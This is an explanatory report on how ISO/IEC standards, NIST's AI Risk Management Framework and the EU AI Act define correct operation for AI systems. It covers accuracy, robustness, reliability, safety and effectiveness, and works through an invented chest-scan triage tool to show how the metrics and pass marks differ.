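# How AI Standards and Guidance Define Robustness, Safety, Reliability and Effectiveness

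## What correct operation means for an AI system and who defines it

Standards bodies, regulators and legislators use the words accuracy, robustness, reliability, safety and effectiveness to say what it means for an artificial intelligence (AI) system to work correctly. Engineers and medical regulators had long applied these words to machines, software and drugs, and each profession brought its own definitions to AI. The definition in force determines what a developer must test, document and prove to show that a system is robust, and a system can meet one body's definition while failing another's on the same data.

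### Why correctness is harder to define for a learned system

A program that calculates income tax has a specification. The law sets the rates, a programmer turns them into rules, and a tester can calculate the tax on a given salary by hand and compare it with the program's answer. Software testers call this source of correct answers a test oracle. They face the "oracle problem" when they have no oracle or cannot trust the one they have. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) describes this problem as a central challenge in testing machine-learning components.

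An AI tool might flag urgent chest scans so that a radiologist reads them first. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what makes a scan urgent, so developers use examples instead of rules. They collect scans that radiologists have already labelled and adjust a model's numerical parameters until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11* (2020), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), names the oracle problem as the main difficulty in testing such systems. These systems "can be poorly specified", so testers struggle to determine the expected result and therefore whether a test has passed.

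The labels are an imperfect substitute for an oracle. Practitioners call them ground truth, but a note in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) cautions that the term does not imply that the labels consistently match the real world. If the radiologist who labelled a scan missed a small collapsed lung, the test counts a tool's correct detection as an error.

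Learned systems also routinely make mistakes. In the same vocabulary, ISO/IEC say that AI that draws on implicit patterns in data, such as a neural network, produces outputs "with a given probability of error". One wrong tax bill proves that the tax program has a bug, but one missed scan proves very little about the scan tool, because its developers never promised to catch them all. Correctness for a learned system therefore means being right at a certain rate over some population of inputs, and somebody has to choose both the rate and the population.

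Retraining a model on different data, such as a new set of scans, also changes how the system behaves, even if the code stays the same. A model that is not retrained can still perform worse as a hospital's patients and equipment change. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) uses "concept drift" to mean a change over time in the statistical properties of input data that lowers a model's performance. Machine-learning researchers often reserve the term for a change in the relation between inputs and right answers, which requires a different remedy. The specification calls for repeating the original model tests periodically once a system is in use.

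More testing helps a developer only up to a point. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023) counts up to 256 to the power 3*n* different colour images of *n* pixels at ordinary colour depth. For a thumbnail ten pixels square, that number has more than 700 digits. Ordinary software also has enormous input spaces, but its rules let a tester generalise from a few cases to many. This is much harder with neural networks, which are hard to explain and sometimes erratic because of their non-linear structure. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 1* (2021) therefore concludes that the inputs in a test are unlikely to vary enough "to provide any guarantees on system performance".

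The contrast with ordinary software is real but easy to overstate. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a 2015 survey of the oracle problem as establishing that complete oracles are theoretically impossible for most real-world software too. Developers of the scan tool can specify the image formats it accepts, how fast it must answer, and the share of urgent scans it must catch, but they lack a specification of the central judgement the hospital buys the tool to make.

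### Verification, validation and the domain of use

Engineers distinguish between verification and validation when they check a system. ISO/IEC define verification, for AI testing, as confirmation through objective evidence "that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Validation is the same kind of confirmation for the requirements of "a specific intended use or application". Suppose the requirements for the scan tool include catching at least 85% of urgent scans. Measuring that percentage is verification, while validation is finding out whether a tool of this kind meets the needs of an emergency department, which uses it to get patients treated sooner. The distinction matters most when the requirement itself is wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* points out that verification cannot expose such a fault, because it checks the system against the specification.

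Machine-learning practitioners use "validation data" in a different sense, to mean data for comparing candidate models during development, which they keep separate from the test data for the final model. ISO/IEC list both senses and offer "development data" as another name for the practitioners' one. A report that a developer "validated" a model may therefore mean only that the developer picked the best of several candidates, without testing it in a hospital.

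Validating an AI system requires a statement of its intended purpose, which is the use, context and conditions specified by the provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market. A related concept, the domain of use, is the bounded set of inputs and conditions in which the system is meant to operate. ISO/IEC give the example of a face-capture system, whose domain might require faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels with more than 70% of the face visible. They call robustness "inseparable from the domain" in which a neural network operates, and they give a medical example. Two images of the same patient are never identical, because the patient shifts slightly, the light changes or later processing adds noise. A robustness claim has to state which of these variations it covers.

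Purpose and domain need separate statements because a user can depart from one while keeping to the other. The scan tool's purpose might be to move urgent scans up the reading list, and its domain might be scans of adults from one type of scanner. A hospital that uses it to prioritize children's scans is working outside the domain, even though the purpose is the same. Another hospital might use it on adults within the domain, but to send unflagged patients home without a radiologist reading their scans, which is a different purpose. The provider's test results support neither use.

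### A worked example

The following figures are invented. The tool processes 10,000 scans, of which 100 are urgent.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Accuracy* is how close a system's outputs are to the true or accepted values, which is roughly how ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022) defines it. For a tool that sorts cases into classes, ISO/IEC define it more narrowly as the proportion of classifications that are correct. By that measure the tool scores (90 + 9,405) / 10,000, or 94.95%. A tool that flags nothing scores 99% because it is right about every scan that is not urgent, but it is useless because it misses every urgent one.

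Doctors and statisticians avoid this problem by reporting two rates. Sensitivity is the share of urgent scans that the tool flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent scans that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. The tool that flags nothing has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

Even with these two rates, staff cannot tell how far to trust an alarm. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are genuine, because non-urgent scans are so common that a 5% error rate among them produces 495 false alarms. At a hospital where 500 of 10,000 scans are urgent, the same tool, with the same two rates, would produce about 450 genuine alarms and 475 false ones, so nearly half would be genuine.

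Test results also depend partly on luck. A tool that caught 90 of 100 urgent scans in one test could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 83% to 94%, using the usual 95% confidence interval. It meets the requirement of 85% if the measured rate is what counts, but not if the lower end of the interval is. The requirement is incomplete unless it specifies which one to use.

*Robustness* is the ability to maintain a level of performance when conditions change. On a second type of scanner, the tool catches only 70 of 100 urgent scans, a drop too large to put down to chance. But if the number of false alarms stays the same, its accuracy falls only from 94.95% to 94.75%, so a developer who reports accuracy alone can present the tool as robust. Whether the drop counts as a robustness failure also depends on the domain of use, and it may not count if the provider specified the tool only for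 the first scanner type.

*Reliability* is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. In daily use, the tool returns no result for ten scans in 10,000, perhaps because the software crashes or a file arrives damaged. This failure rate doesn't measure whether the other results are right. A missed urgent scan could reasonably count as a failure too. Counting misses would roughly double the failure rate, and counting false alarms would multiply it by about fifty, so a reliability figure means little unless its author defines failure.

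Most standards define *safety* as the absence of unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment. Whether the ten missed scans endanger anyone depends on what happens to scans that the tool does not flag. If a radiologist still reads every scan promptly, a patient whose scan is missed only loses priority in the queue. If the hospital has come to rely on the tool and lets unflagged scans wait for days, patients could die from the same ten misses, even though the error rate is the same.

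*Effectiveness* is the extent to which using a system achieves the intended result, in this case earlier treatment. Here it depends on what staff do with the alarms. If they open every flagged scan at once, they will find 90 of the 100 urgent cases by reading 585 scans instead of 10,000. But after seeing five or six false alarms for every genuine one, staff may start to ignore them, and then no patient benefits from the tool's 90% sensitivity.

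### Who writes the definitions, and which of them bind

Much of the international vocabulary comes from SC 42, the artificial intelligence subcommittee of JTC 1, which is the joint technical committee of ISO and IEC for information technology. National bodies in Japan, Australia, India and Brazil, among others, have adopted the ISO/IEC (2022) terminology standard word for word. The European counterpart is JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. It is responsible for adopting suitable international standards and writing European ones to support EU law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes its own guidance. Sector regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical devices, define terms for the products they regulate, and legislators write definitions into law,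 as the EU did in its AI Act of 2024.

The ISO/IEC trustworthiness vocabulary gives more than one definition of some characteristics, for use in different domains. Standards and legislation can also differ in purpose. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) observes in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

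Legislation and the rules that regulators make under it are binding. ISO/IEC standards and NIST's framework for managing AI risk are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. Following a voluntary standard is not in itself a legal defence. The British edition of the AI vocabulary from BSI (2023), the UK's national standards body, carries the notice that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

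Harmonised standards sit between the two. The Commission requests these standards to add technical detail to EU law. A company may ignore them, but one that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. This presumption also depends on the Commission reviewing the finished standard against the Act and then citing it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes. The JRC notes that documents containing only guidance do not qualify. That excludes JTC 21's planned overview of key terms, CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

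So far, only one AI standard, EN 18286, has become a harmonised standard under the Act. It took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first in support of the Act. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the procedures the company uses to run its work. The other standards were still in development that month, after the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). No harmonised standard yet specifies what accuracy or robustness requires of a high-risk system, although the duties take effect on 2 December 2027 for some such systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review counts medical devices among those products,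 so the later date would probably apply to the scan tool.

Because these texts carry legal weight, outsiders have begun to ask how the committees write them. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

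Three more terms describe how a provider convinces others. Assurance is reasoned evidence that justifies confidence in a claim about a system. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that those requirements are met.

Standards, guidance and law take five main approaches to correct operation. ISO/IEC committees define it as measured quality, while NIST and other national institutes define it as trustworthiness in a particular context. Functional safety engineers, who work on systems whose malfunction could injure someone, define it as freedom from unacceptable risk. Medical device regulators look for demonstrated benefit to patients, and the EU AI Act makes accuracy and robustness legal requirements. The approaches differ on four questions: which disturbances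 a system must withstand and how much it may degrade, whether tests before release can show reliability in use, whether the definitions fit general-purpose models and agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and what an assessment or certificate confirms.

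## Correct operation as measured quality in ISO/IEC standards

ISO/IEC committees treat correct operation as a set of named product characteristics, each with its own measure. This helps buyers compare products. For example, one vendor may advertise "95% accuracy" and another "90% sensitivity", though both figures could describe the same scan tool. A hospital can compare the two products only if both vendors report the same characteristic, with the same definition and measure. ISO/IEC 22989, the AI terminology standard, gives this reason in its introduction: shared concepts let people compare the quality of products on the market.

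ISO/IEC (2023) say that ISO/IEC 25010, their general model of product quality, can be used to set test objectives, acceptance criteria and measures. A hospital can write a characteristic and a required value into its purchase contract, a tester can build a test from them, and a regulator can cite the definition instead of writing its own. A hospital that has specified sensitivity and speed can also use the model's characteristics as a checklist and notice that it forgot to specify how staff override the tool, or how soon the tool must be running again after a power cut.

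ISO/IEC TS 5723, the trustworthiness vocabulary, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way", and a note adds that verifiability includes measurability. A vendor who calls a tool robust without offering measurements has not shown that it is trustworthy in this sense.

### The quality model for AI systems

ISO/IEC 25010 belongs to the SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation) family of standards and was written with conventional software in mind. A draft of the family's AI extension, ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO/IEC, 2022), notes that an earlier technical report had found SQuaRE insufficient for the unpredictable, data-driven nature of AI systems. In response, the committee kept the general model and changed it where AI systems differ.

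The first edition of ISO/IEC 25059 appeared in June 2023. CEN approved it unchanged as a European standard in August 2024, which obliges the national standards bodies of 34 countries to adopt it (ISO/IEC, 2024). CEN's approval does not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25059 remains the published standard, but a second edition is in preparation. National bodies voted on the draft between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026, and CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025) gives a forecast publication date of July 2027. In mid-2026 ISO still listed the project at "close of voting", although arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary by a project that publishes reference material for software architects, already calls the new edition a final draft.

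The draft second edition takes over the nine characteristics of the current ISO/IEC 25010: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Each has sub-characteristics. For AI systems, the draft modifies functional correctness and adds six others:

| Characteristic | Sub-characteristic added for AI | What it covers |
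|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Functional adaptability | Learning from data or past actions and using this in later predictions |
| Performance efficiency | Environmental sustainability | Effects on ecosystems now and in future |
| Interaction capability | User controllability | Whether a user can intervene in time |
| Interaction capability | Transparency | Whether the right people get appropriate information about the system |
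| Reliability | Robustness | Keeping functional correctness when circumstances change |
| Security | Intervenability | Whether an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm |

ISO/IEC (2026) list the addition of safety among the major changes in the second edition of ISO/IEC 25010, published in November 2023. The first AI quality model came out five months earlier and built on the older list, so its product characteristics did not include safety. The new draft divides safety into operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning and safe integration. For the scan tool, "fail safe" could mean that a crash leaves all scans in the queue in order of arrival.

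### Correctness, reliability and the word "performance"

ISO/IEC 25010 defines functional correctness, a part of functional suitability, as the degree to which a product provides "the correct results with the needed degree of precision". For AI, CEN replace the general standard's note with a warning that such systems do not usually provide functional correctness "in all observed circumstances". According to the 2022 draft, developers expect a certain error rate and therefore have to measure both correctness and incorrectness carefully.

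Robustness sits elsewhere, under reliability. The reference page *Reliability* gives the four general parts of reliability in ISO/IEC 25010, which are easy to apply to the scan tool:

- *Faultlessness* is performing without fault in normal operation. The tool loses some when it returns no result for ten scans in 10,000.
- *Availability* is being operational and accessible when someone needs it. A tool that is down for about nine hours a year is available 99.9% of the time.
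- *Fault tolerance* is operating as intended despite hardware or software faults, for example when one of two servers fails and the tool keeps sorting scans.
- *Recoverability* is restoring the affected data and the desired state after an interruption. After a power cut, the tool should bring back the reading list with its flags.

A tool could do well on all four and still miss half the urgent scans from a new type of scanner, even though nothing has crashed and no component is faulty. The quality model covers this failure under the added sub-characteristic of robustness.

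The boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. If a contract defines the tool's function as "flag urgent scans", every miss is arguably a fault, whereas "flag at least 85% of urgent scans" allows some misses. The 2022 draft also places robustness under reliability but, in the same clause, includes reliability among the things that the conditions for robustness encompass.

The word "performance" is also ambiguous. Software engineers usually use it to mean how fast a program runs and how efficiently it uses resources, while AI engineers use it to mean how well a system does its task. arc42 reproduces this explanation from a final draft of ISO/IEC 25059, which calls the first sense "performance efficiency" and the second "functional correctness". ISO/IEC 22989 defines performance more broadly as a "measurable result".

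ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness as maintaining a "level of performance". A software engineer would read "performance" as speed, and would call the scan tool robust if it handled noisy scans as fast as clean ones, however many it got wrong. The second-edition draft of ISO/IEC 25059 rules out that reading by defining robustness as maintaining functional correctness. Under this definition, a tool that slows from ten seconds to ten minutes on a busy night has a performance efficiency problem but may still be robust.

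### From functional correctness to classification metrics

To measure functional correctness, testers need a metric as well as a definition. For tools that sort cases into classes, the 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 25059 refers to ISO/IEC TS 4213 (ISO/IEC, 2022), which sets out methods for measuring the classification performance of machine learning models. The common metrics combine the four counts in the scan tool's table of results in different ways.

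Besides accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, practitioners often report *precision*, which is the share of alarms that are genuine. This is not the precision in ISO/IEC's definition of functional correctness, where the word means exactness. They also use the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number:

F1 = 2 × genuine alarms / (2 × genuine alarms + false alarms + misses)

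The scan tool's F1 is 180 / (180 + 495 + 10), or about 26%. Its correctness is therefore 95% by accuracy, 90% by sensitivity, 15% by precision and 26% by F1, and all four figures are right. Like precision, F1 depends on how common urgent scans are. It is about 63% at the hospital where 500 of 10,000 scans are urgent.

The outcome counts depend on a threshold that the developer chooses. Most classifiers give each case a score, and the tool raises an alarm when the score is above the threshold. Suppose lowering the threshold raises sensitivity from 90% to 97% and reduces specificity from 95% to 85%. Among 10,000 scans, the tool now catches seven more urgent cases and raises 990 more false alarms. Accuracy drops to about 85% and F1 to about 12%, but an emergency department might well prefer the lower threshold.

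Some measures do not require choosing a threshold. One is the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen urgent scan scores higher than a randomly chosen non-urgent one, counting ties as half. It is useful for comparing models, but a hospital has to run the tool at one threshold, and the area does not show how many patients the tool will miss there.

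TS 4213 covers only classification. On 29 May 2026, ISO/IEC (2026) registered a draft International Standard that will replace it and, according to ISO, also cover regression (predicting a number), clustering and recommendation. The committee is preparing a separate document for language tasks, such as writing the radiology report itself.

### Product quality and quality in use

Metrics like these describe a product. A separate ISO/IEC model, ISO/IEC 25019, covers *quality in use*, which arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019* describes as the effect of using a system, in a specified context, on the people it influences. The standard's 2023 edition has three main characteristics. Beneficialness is how much benefit results from use. Freedom from risk is how far the product mitigates risks to life, health, finances, society or the environment, among other things. Acceptability concerns whether people respond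 favourably to the product.

Effectiveness is part of quality in use, although it is not one of the three headings. The 2011 model listed it as a separate characteristic. The current model places usability under beneficialness, and ISO's ergonomics standards define usability partly in terms of effectiveness in achieving goals. If staff learn to ignore the scan tool's alarms, its quality in use falls even though its product quality is unchanged.

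Freedom from risk can differ from product safety in the same way. A vendor can build in a hazard warning and test that it appears, but the warning protects a patient only if someone on duty reads it.

The claim that every characteristic has a measure is weaker for quality in use than for product quality. *Measurement and quantification of quality characteristics in quality-in-use* notes that the 2023 revision created a need for new ways to measure beneficialness, acceptability and usability, partly because the model now considers a wider range of affected people. The AI extension makes measurement harder by adding "societal and ethical risk mitigation". This single entry includes fairness, privacy, accountability, respect for the rule of law and labour practices, so one number for all of it would be hard to interpret.

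To address the gap, ISO/IEC are working on a new edition of ISO/IEC 25058, which ISO lists as under development, with measures and evaluation guidance for the ISO/IEC 25059 models. Some of the difficulty will remain whatever the new edition says, because a vendor can measure a tool's sensitivity before selling it, but whether the tool leads to earlier treatment can only be measured in a hospital that uses it.

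### How the ISO/IEC wordings differ

ISO/IEC documents define several of the key words differently, which is awkward for an approach whose main appeal is shared definitions. The *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a working document by experts in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, collects the definitions from the subcommittee's AI standards. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) borrows heavily from the TS 5723 vocabulary and quotes several of its entries. The table paraphrases these definitions alongside those in the quality models.

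| Term | ISO/IEC 22989 | ISO/IEC TS 5723 | ISO/IEC 25010 and 25059 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No entry among its trustworthiness terms | Closeness of results to true or accepted values | Functional correctness: correct results with the needed precision |
| Reliability | Consistent intended behaviour and results | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | Performing specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period |
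| Resilience | Recovering quickly after an incident | Withstanding adverse events, or degrading gracefully (as NIST adapts it) | No entry; fault tolerance and recoverability come closest |
| Robustness | Maintaining performance under any circumstances | Maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances | Degree of maintaining functional correctness under any circumstances |
| Safety | No entry among its trustworthiness terms | Not endangering life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Degree of avoiding harm in a specified context of use |

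Functional correctness differs from accuracy in that it refers to a need. A tool that measures tumours to within 3 millimetres has the same accuracy for every customer, but it provides functionally correct results to a surgeon who needs measurements within 5 millimetres and not to one who needs them within 1 millimetre.

The definitions of reliability differ in what they require a developer to state. TS 5723 and ISO/IEC 25010 require a time period and a set of conditions, such as "over 30 days at up to 500 scans a day". ISO/IEC 22989 requires neither. Its wording comes from ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary of information security, which may explain why it differs so much from an engineer's definition. TS 5723 gives two definitions of reliability, one for systems in general and one for cybersecurity.

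NIST and ISO/IEC 22989 differ on whether a system that keeps running through a failure counts as resilient. If a server fails and a second one takes over without interruption, the scan tool has withstood the event, which is enough under NIST's definition, adapted from TS 5723. The ISO/IEC 22989 definition covers only recovery, and the tool had nothing to recover from. That definition also doesn't specify how fast a recovery must be to count as happening "quickly".

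The documents' definitions of safety differ on whether some danger is acceptable. A 2020 ISO/IEC overview of AI trustworthiness defined safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", which allows for a tolerable rate of missed scans. The TS 5723 definition that NIST quotes refers instead to states in which someone is in danger. It has no explicit allowance for tolerable risk, but the phrase "under defined conditions" limits the claim. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 marks both the 2020 definition of safety and the same overview's definition of effectiveness (the extent to which planned results are achieved) as early working definitions that are now deprecated.

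### "Any circumstances" or "a variety of circumstances"

The definitions of robustness in ISO/IEC 22989 and TS 5723 differ by only a few words, but the difference changes what a vendor has to prove. Read literally, no system maintains its performance under *any* circumstances. For example, a tool that flags urgent cases in medical scans cannot find them in blank images from a broken scanner. No test could show that a tool even came close to meeting this requirement.

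By contrast, a definition that refers to *a variety of* circumstances is too easy to meet, because it sets no minimum number of circumstances and does not require difficult ones. A vendor who tests the tool on two types of scanner and finds no drop in performance could claim to meet the definition, and the claim would be hard to disprove.

Suppose a hospital's contract requires the tool to be "robust" and cites one of these documents, and the tool works on two types of scanner but fails on a third. The vendor has broken the contract if the document says "any", but if it says "a variety of", the vendor can point to the two scanners that worked, and the hospital bears the loss from the untested condition. A court might read either phrase more sensibly, but it would have to supply the missing list of conditions itself.

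ISO/IEC 25059 softens the "any" in ISO/IEC 22989's definition of robustness by changing an ability into a degree, a change ISO/IEC note in the 2022 draft. A tool can then be more or less robust without having to work in every circumstance, which is much closer to how engineers use the word. But someone has to decide how much each circumstance counts towards a single degree of robustness. For example, a tool that works on nine of ten scanner types looks highly robust if every type counts equally, but it won't work on the tenth type for a hospital that owns one.

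The documents also differ on what counts as a circumstance. The 2022 draft mentions unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid inputs, and external interference. The 2021 overview of neural network robustness deals mainly with input data, but a note to its definition includes hardware failure. That brings robustness close to fault tolerance, so a developer who reports both could count the same server failure twice.

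The most useful correction so far is in a draft on statistical methods for testing neural networks. ISO/IEC (2025) keep "any circumstances" as the general goal but distinguish two kinds of robustness by the system's domain of use. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the domain, such as background noise for a system that recognises the German spoken in Germany. Out-of-distribution robustness concerns conditions that typically lie outside it, such as Austrian German. An organisation must document its domain and state which kind of robustness it is assessing. A hospital can use that information to tell whether a claim covers its own scanners, which it could not tell from "any" or "a variety of" alone.

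### Who sets the pass mark

The main objection to the ISO/IEC approach is that a list of characteristics sets no pass mark and does not rank the characteristics. ISO/IEC 25059 defines functional correctness, but a hospital cannot use it to decide whether 90% sensitivity is enough. The 2022 draft acknowledges possible trade-offs between functional correctness, robustness and performance efficiency, but leaves them unresolved. It also warns that more functional adaptability is not necessarily better, because a system that learns from its own past choices can reinforce its mistakes.

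Suppose a hospital is comparing two hypothetical tools. Tool A catches 92% of urgent scans from the hospital's main scanner and 70% from its second scanner, while tool B catches 86% from each. Tool A has better functional correctness under the usual conditions, and tool B is more robust. Tool A catches more urgent scans overall if more than about 73% of them come from the main scanner, and tool B catches more if the share is lower. Even when tool A would catch more, the hospital might choose tool B on the grounds that a patient's chances should not depend on which scanner is used.

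ISO/IEC leaves these decisions to the user of the model. Under the 2022 draft, evaluating how well a system fulfils its task requires someone "to specify quality requirements with evaluation measures". The 2025 draft on neural networks goes further and requires an organisation to set a threshold that takes account of the task and context before the robustness assessment, and to justify the choice in its documentation.

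The reply is good as far as it goes. No committee could pick one sensitivity that suits both an emergency department and an app that sorts holiday photos, and the choice between tools A and B depends on facts that only the hospital has. Setting the threshold in advance also prevents a developer from running the test first and then declaring the result good enough.

However, "the user of the model" is often the developer. A hospital with a good procurement team can write its own requirements into the contract, but a small clinic will probably accept the developer's thresholds. The 2025 draft also gives developers some room to set a low threshold. If the organisation sets no threshold at the start of a project, it must set one during design, "considering a baseline performance evaluation", and by then it may have a fair idea of what threshold the system can meet. The written justification is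 the main safeguard, but it only helps buyers who get to read it.

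## Correct operation as trustworthiness in context in NIST and other national guidance

Whoever applies ISO/IEC's quality models sets the pass mark. NIST makes that choice central to its approach. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023 for organisations that build or use AI, treats correct operation as one part of trustworthiness, which people have to judge for a particular use.

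### Why the setting matters

Alarm thresholds show why one rule for everybody would work badly. Lowering the scan tool's threshold, in the earlier example, finds seven more urgent cases among 10,000 scans and adds 990 false alarms. If a hospital's radiologists read every scan within the hour anyway, the false alarms only change the order in which scans are read. Another hospital might page an on-call radiologist for every alarm at night. If each false alarm takes two minutes to dismiss, the extra ones add 33 hours of work, or nearly five hours for each additional urgent case. The better threshold may therefore differ between the two hospitals, even though the software and its error rates are the same.

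The properties of a system also affect one another. NIST gives the example of an organisation choosing between predictive accuracy and interpretability, which concerns what an output means to the person using it. For the scan tool, this could be a choice between a neural network and a simpler model that misses more urgent scans but shows the radiologist what its output was based on. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can also make a system less accurate, which in turn affects decisions about fairness. For example, if a clinic has only a few dozen patients from one minority, blurring their records to protect their privacy might leave the model too little to learn from.

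Measurement can show how large such a trade-off is, but NIST argues that it cannot determine which side to prefer, because that depends on the values at stake. NIST says organisations should make that choice in a way that is "both transparent and appropriately justifiable".

Adding up separate scores for each property would hide these conflicts. A tool could score well on security, privacy and transparency and still be inaccurate, which the framework calls undesirable. The framework describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so a good score on one property cannot make up for a bad score on another. NIST therefore recommends using human judgement to choose the metrics and their exact thresholds, with help from experts who know the setting.

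### Valid and reliable as the base

NIST's framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable, safe, and both secure and resilient. It should also protect privacy, be explainable and interpretable, treat people fairly by keeping harmful bias under control, and be accountable and transparent. Being valid and reliable is a necessary condition for trustworthiness, and NIST's diagram shows it as the base for the other characteristics. The diagram places "accountable and transparent" alongside all the others, partly because outsiders struggle to tell whether an opaque system has any of them.

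Putting validity first makes sense, since a fair and private tool that misses most urgent scans is useless. But the framework sets no minimum level of validity and places trustworthiness on a spectrum, so an organisation has to decide how much validity is enough before it can use this necessary condition to rule out any system.

NIST does not define "valid", but it defines validation in the usual way, by reference to a specific intended use. Even validity, which is part of the base for NIST's other trustworthiness characteristics, therefore depends on context. The scan tool may be valid for reordering a reading list but not for deciding which patients can go home.

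NIST quotes the definition of reliability in ISO/IEC TS 5723 and adds that reliability is a goal for "overall correctness" under the conditions of expected use, over a period that can include the system's entire lifetime. On that reading, both missed scans and crashes make a tool for flagging urgent scans less reliable. The quoted definition leaves open whether missed scans count.

The guidance on accuracy is more concrete. NIST says every accuracy measurement should come with details of the test method and a clearly defined, realistic test set that represents the conditions of expected use. Suppose a developer tests the scan tool on a set in which half the scans are urgent. About 95% of its alarms will be genuine, compared with about 15% in the hospital, where only one scan in a hundred is urgent. Both figures are correct, but the hospital needs the 15% figure to plan its staffing.

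Accuracy measures should also take account of how people and the system work together. For the scan tool, that could mean measuring what radiologists catch with its help, as well as what it flags alone. The framework says developers "may" break results down by data segment, which leaves the step optional even though it can change the conclusion. If the tool catches 57 of 60 urgent scans from younger adults and 33 of 40 from older ones, its sensitivity is 90% overall but 82.5% for older patients, below the hospital's requirement of 85%. With only 40 cases, the true figure for older patients could be anywhere from about 68% to 91%, so the result justifies collecting more data but does not yet prove a fault.

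### Robustness as limiting harm

NIST also takes its definition of robustness from TS 5723, with the "variety of circumstances" wording, and again goes further in its explanation. It says that robustness covers a broad set of conditions, "including uses of AI systems not initially anticipated", and that a system in an unexpected setting should also perform in ways that "minimize potential harms to people".

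NIST's explanation of robustness includes unanticipated uses, which makes it harder for a provider to use the specified domain of use as an excuse. If a provider specified the scan tool for adults and a hospital uses it on children, the provider can reply that the test results never covered children. But how the tool handles a child's scan still matters to its robustness as NIST explains it.

If the tool recognises a child's scan as unfamiliar, gives it no score and sends it straight to a radiologist, it has failed to maintain functional correctness under the ISO/IEC 25059 definition. Under NIST's explanation, it has still done at least part of what robustness requires, because it has limited harm. The explanation is not entirely consistent, however, because it also requires a system to "perform exactly as it does under expected uses", which a tool that gives no score does not do.

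A tester can check for this kind of caution by feeding the tool children's scans, blank images and photographs of cats, and counting how many it rejects. These tests can't cover every unanticipated use, but they can show whether the tool has any way of detecting inputs it wasn't designed to handle.

### Safety, security and resilience

NIST treats "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics. The separation is useful because a system can have either without the other. If a hospital uses a tool to flag urgent scans and lets unflagged scans wait for days, it can endanger patients without any attack or crash. A thief can also copy patient data from a tool that never misses an urgent scan.

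Safety in the framework depends on responsible design by the company that builds a system, clear information for the organisations that deploy it, and responsible decisions by those organisations and their users. Risks of serious injury or death take priority and require the most thorough risk management. Practical measures include simulation, testing within the domain of use, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down.

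Security concerns attacks and unauthorised access. The threats NIST names include adversarial examples (inputs an attacker has altered to cause a wrong output), data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and theft of models or training data. In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a separate draft vocabulary of such attacks, focused on AI agents, and invited comments until 18 December.

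Resilience is the least settled of these terms. The framework first describes a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected events or degrade gracefully, but a paragraph later it describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function afterwards, which is closer to the ISO/IEC 22989 definition. NIST also treats resilience as part of security and relates it to robustness, so an organisation that reports on all three could list the same attack under each.

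### A framework under revision

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that it is being revised. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The framework's explanations of accuracy, reliability, robustness and safety mention none of these subjects, so the instruction did not by itself require NIST to change those explanations.

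On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. Version 1.0 remains the latest finished version.

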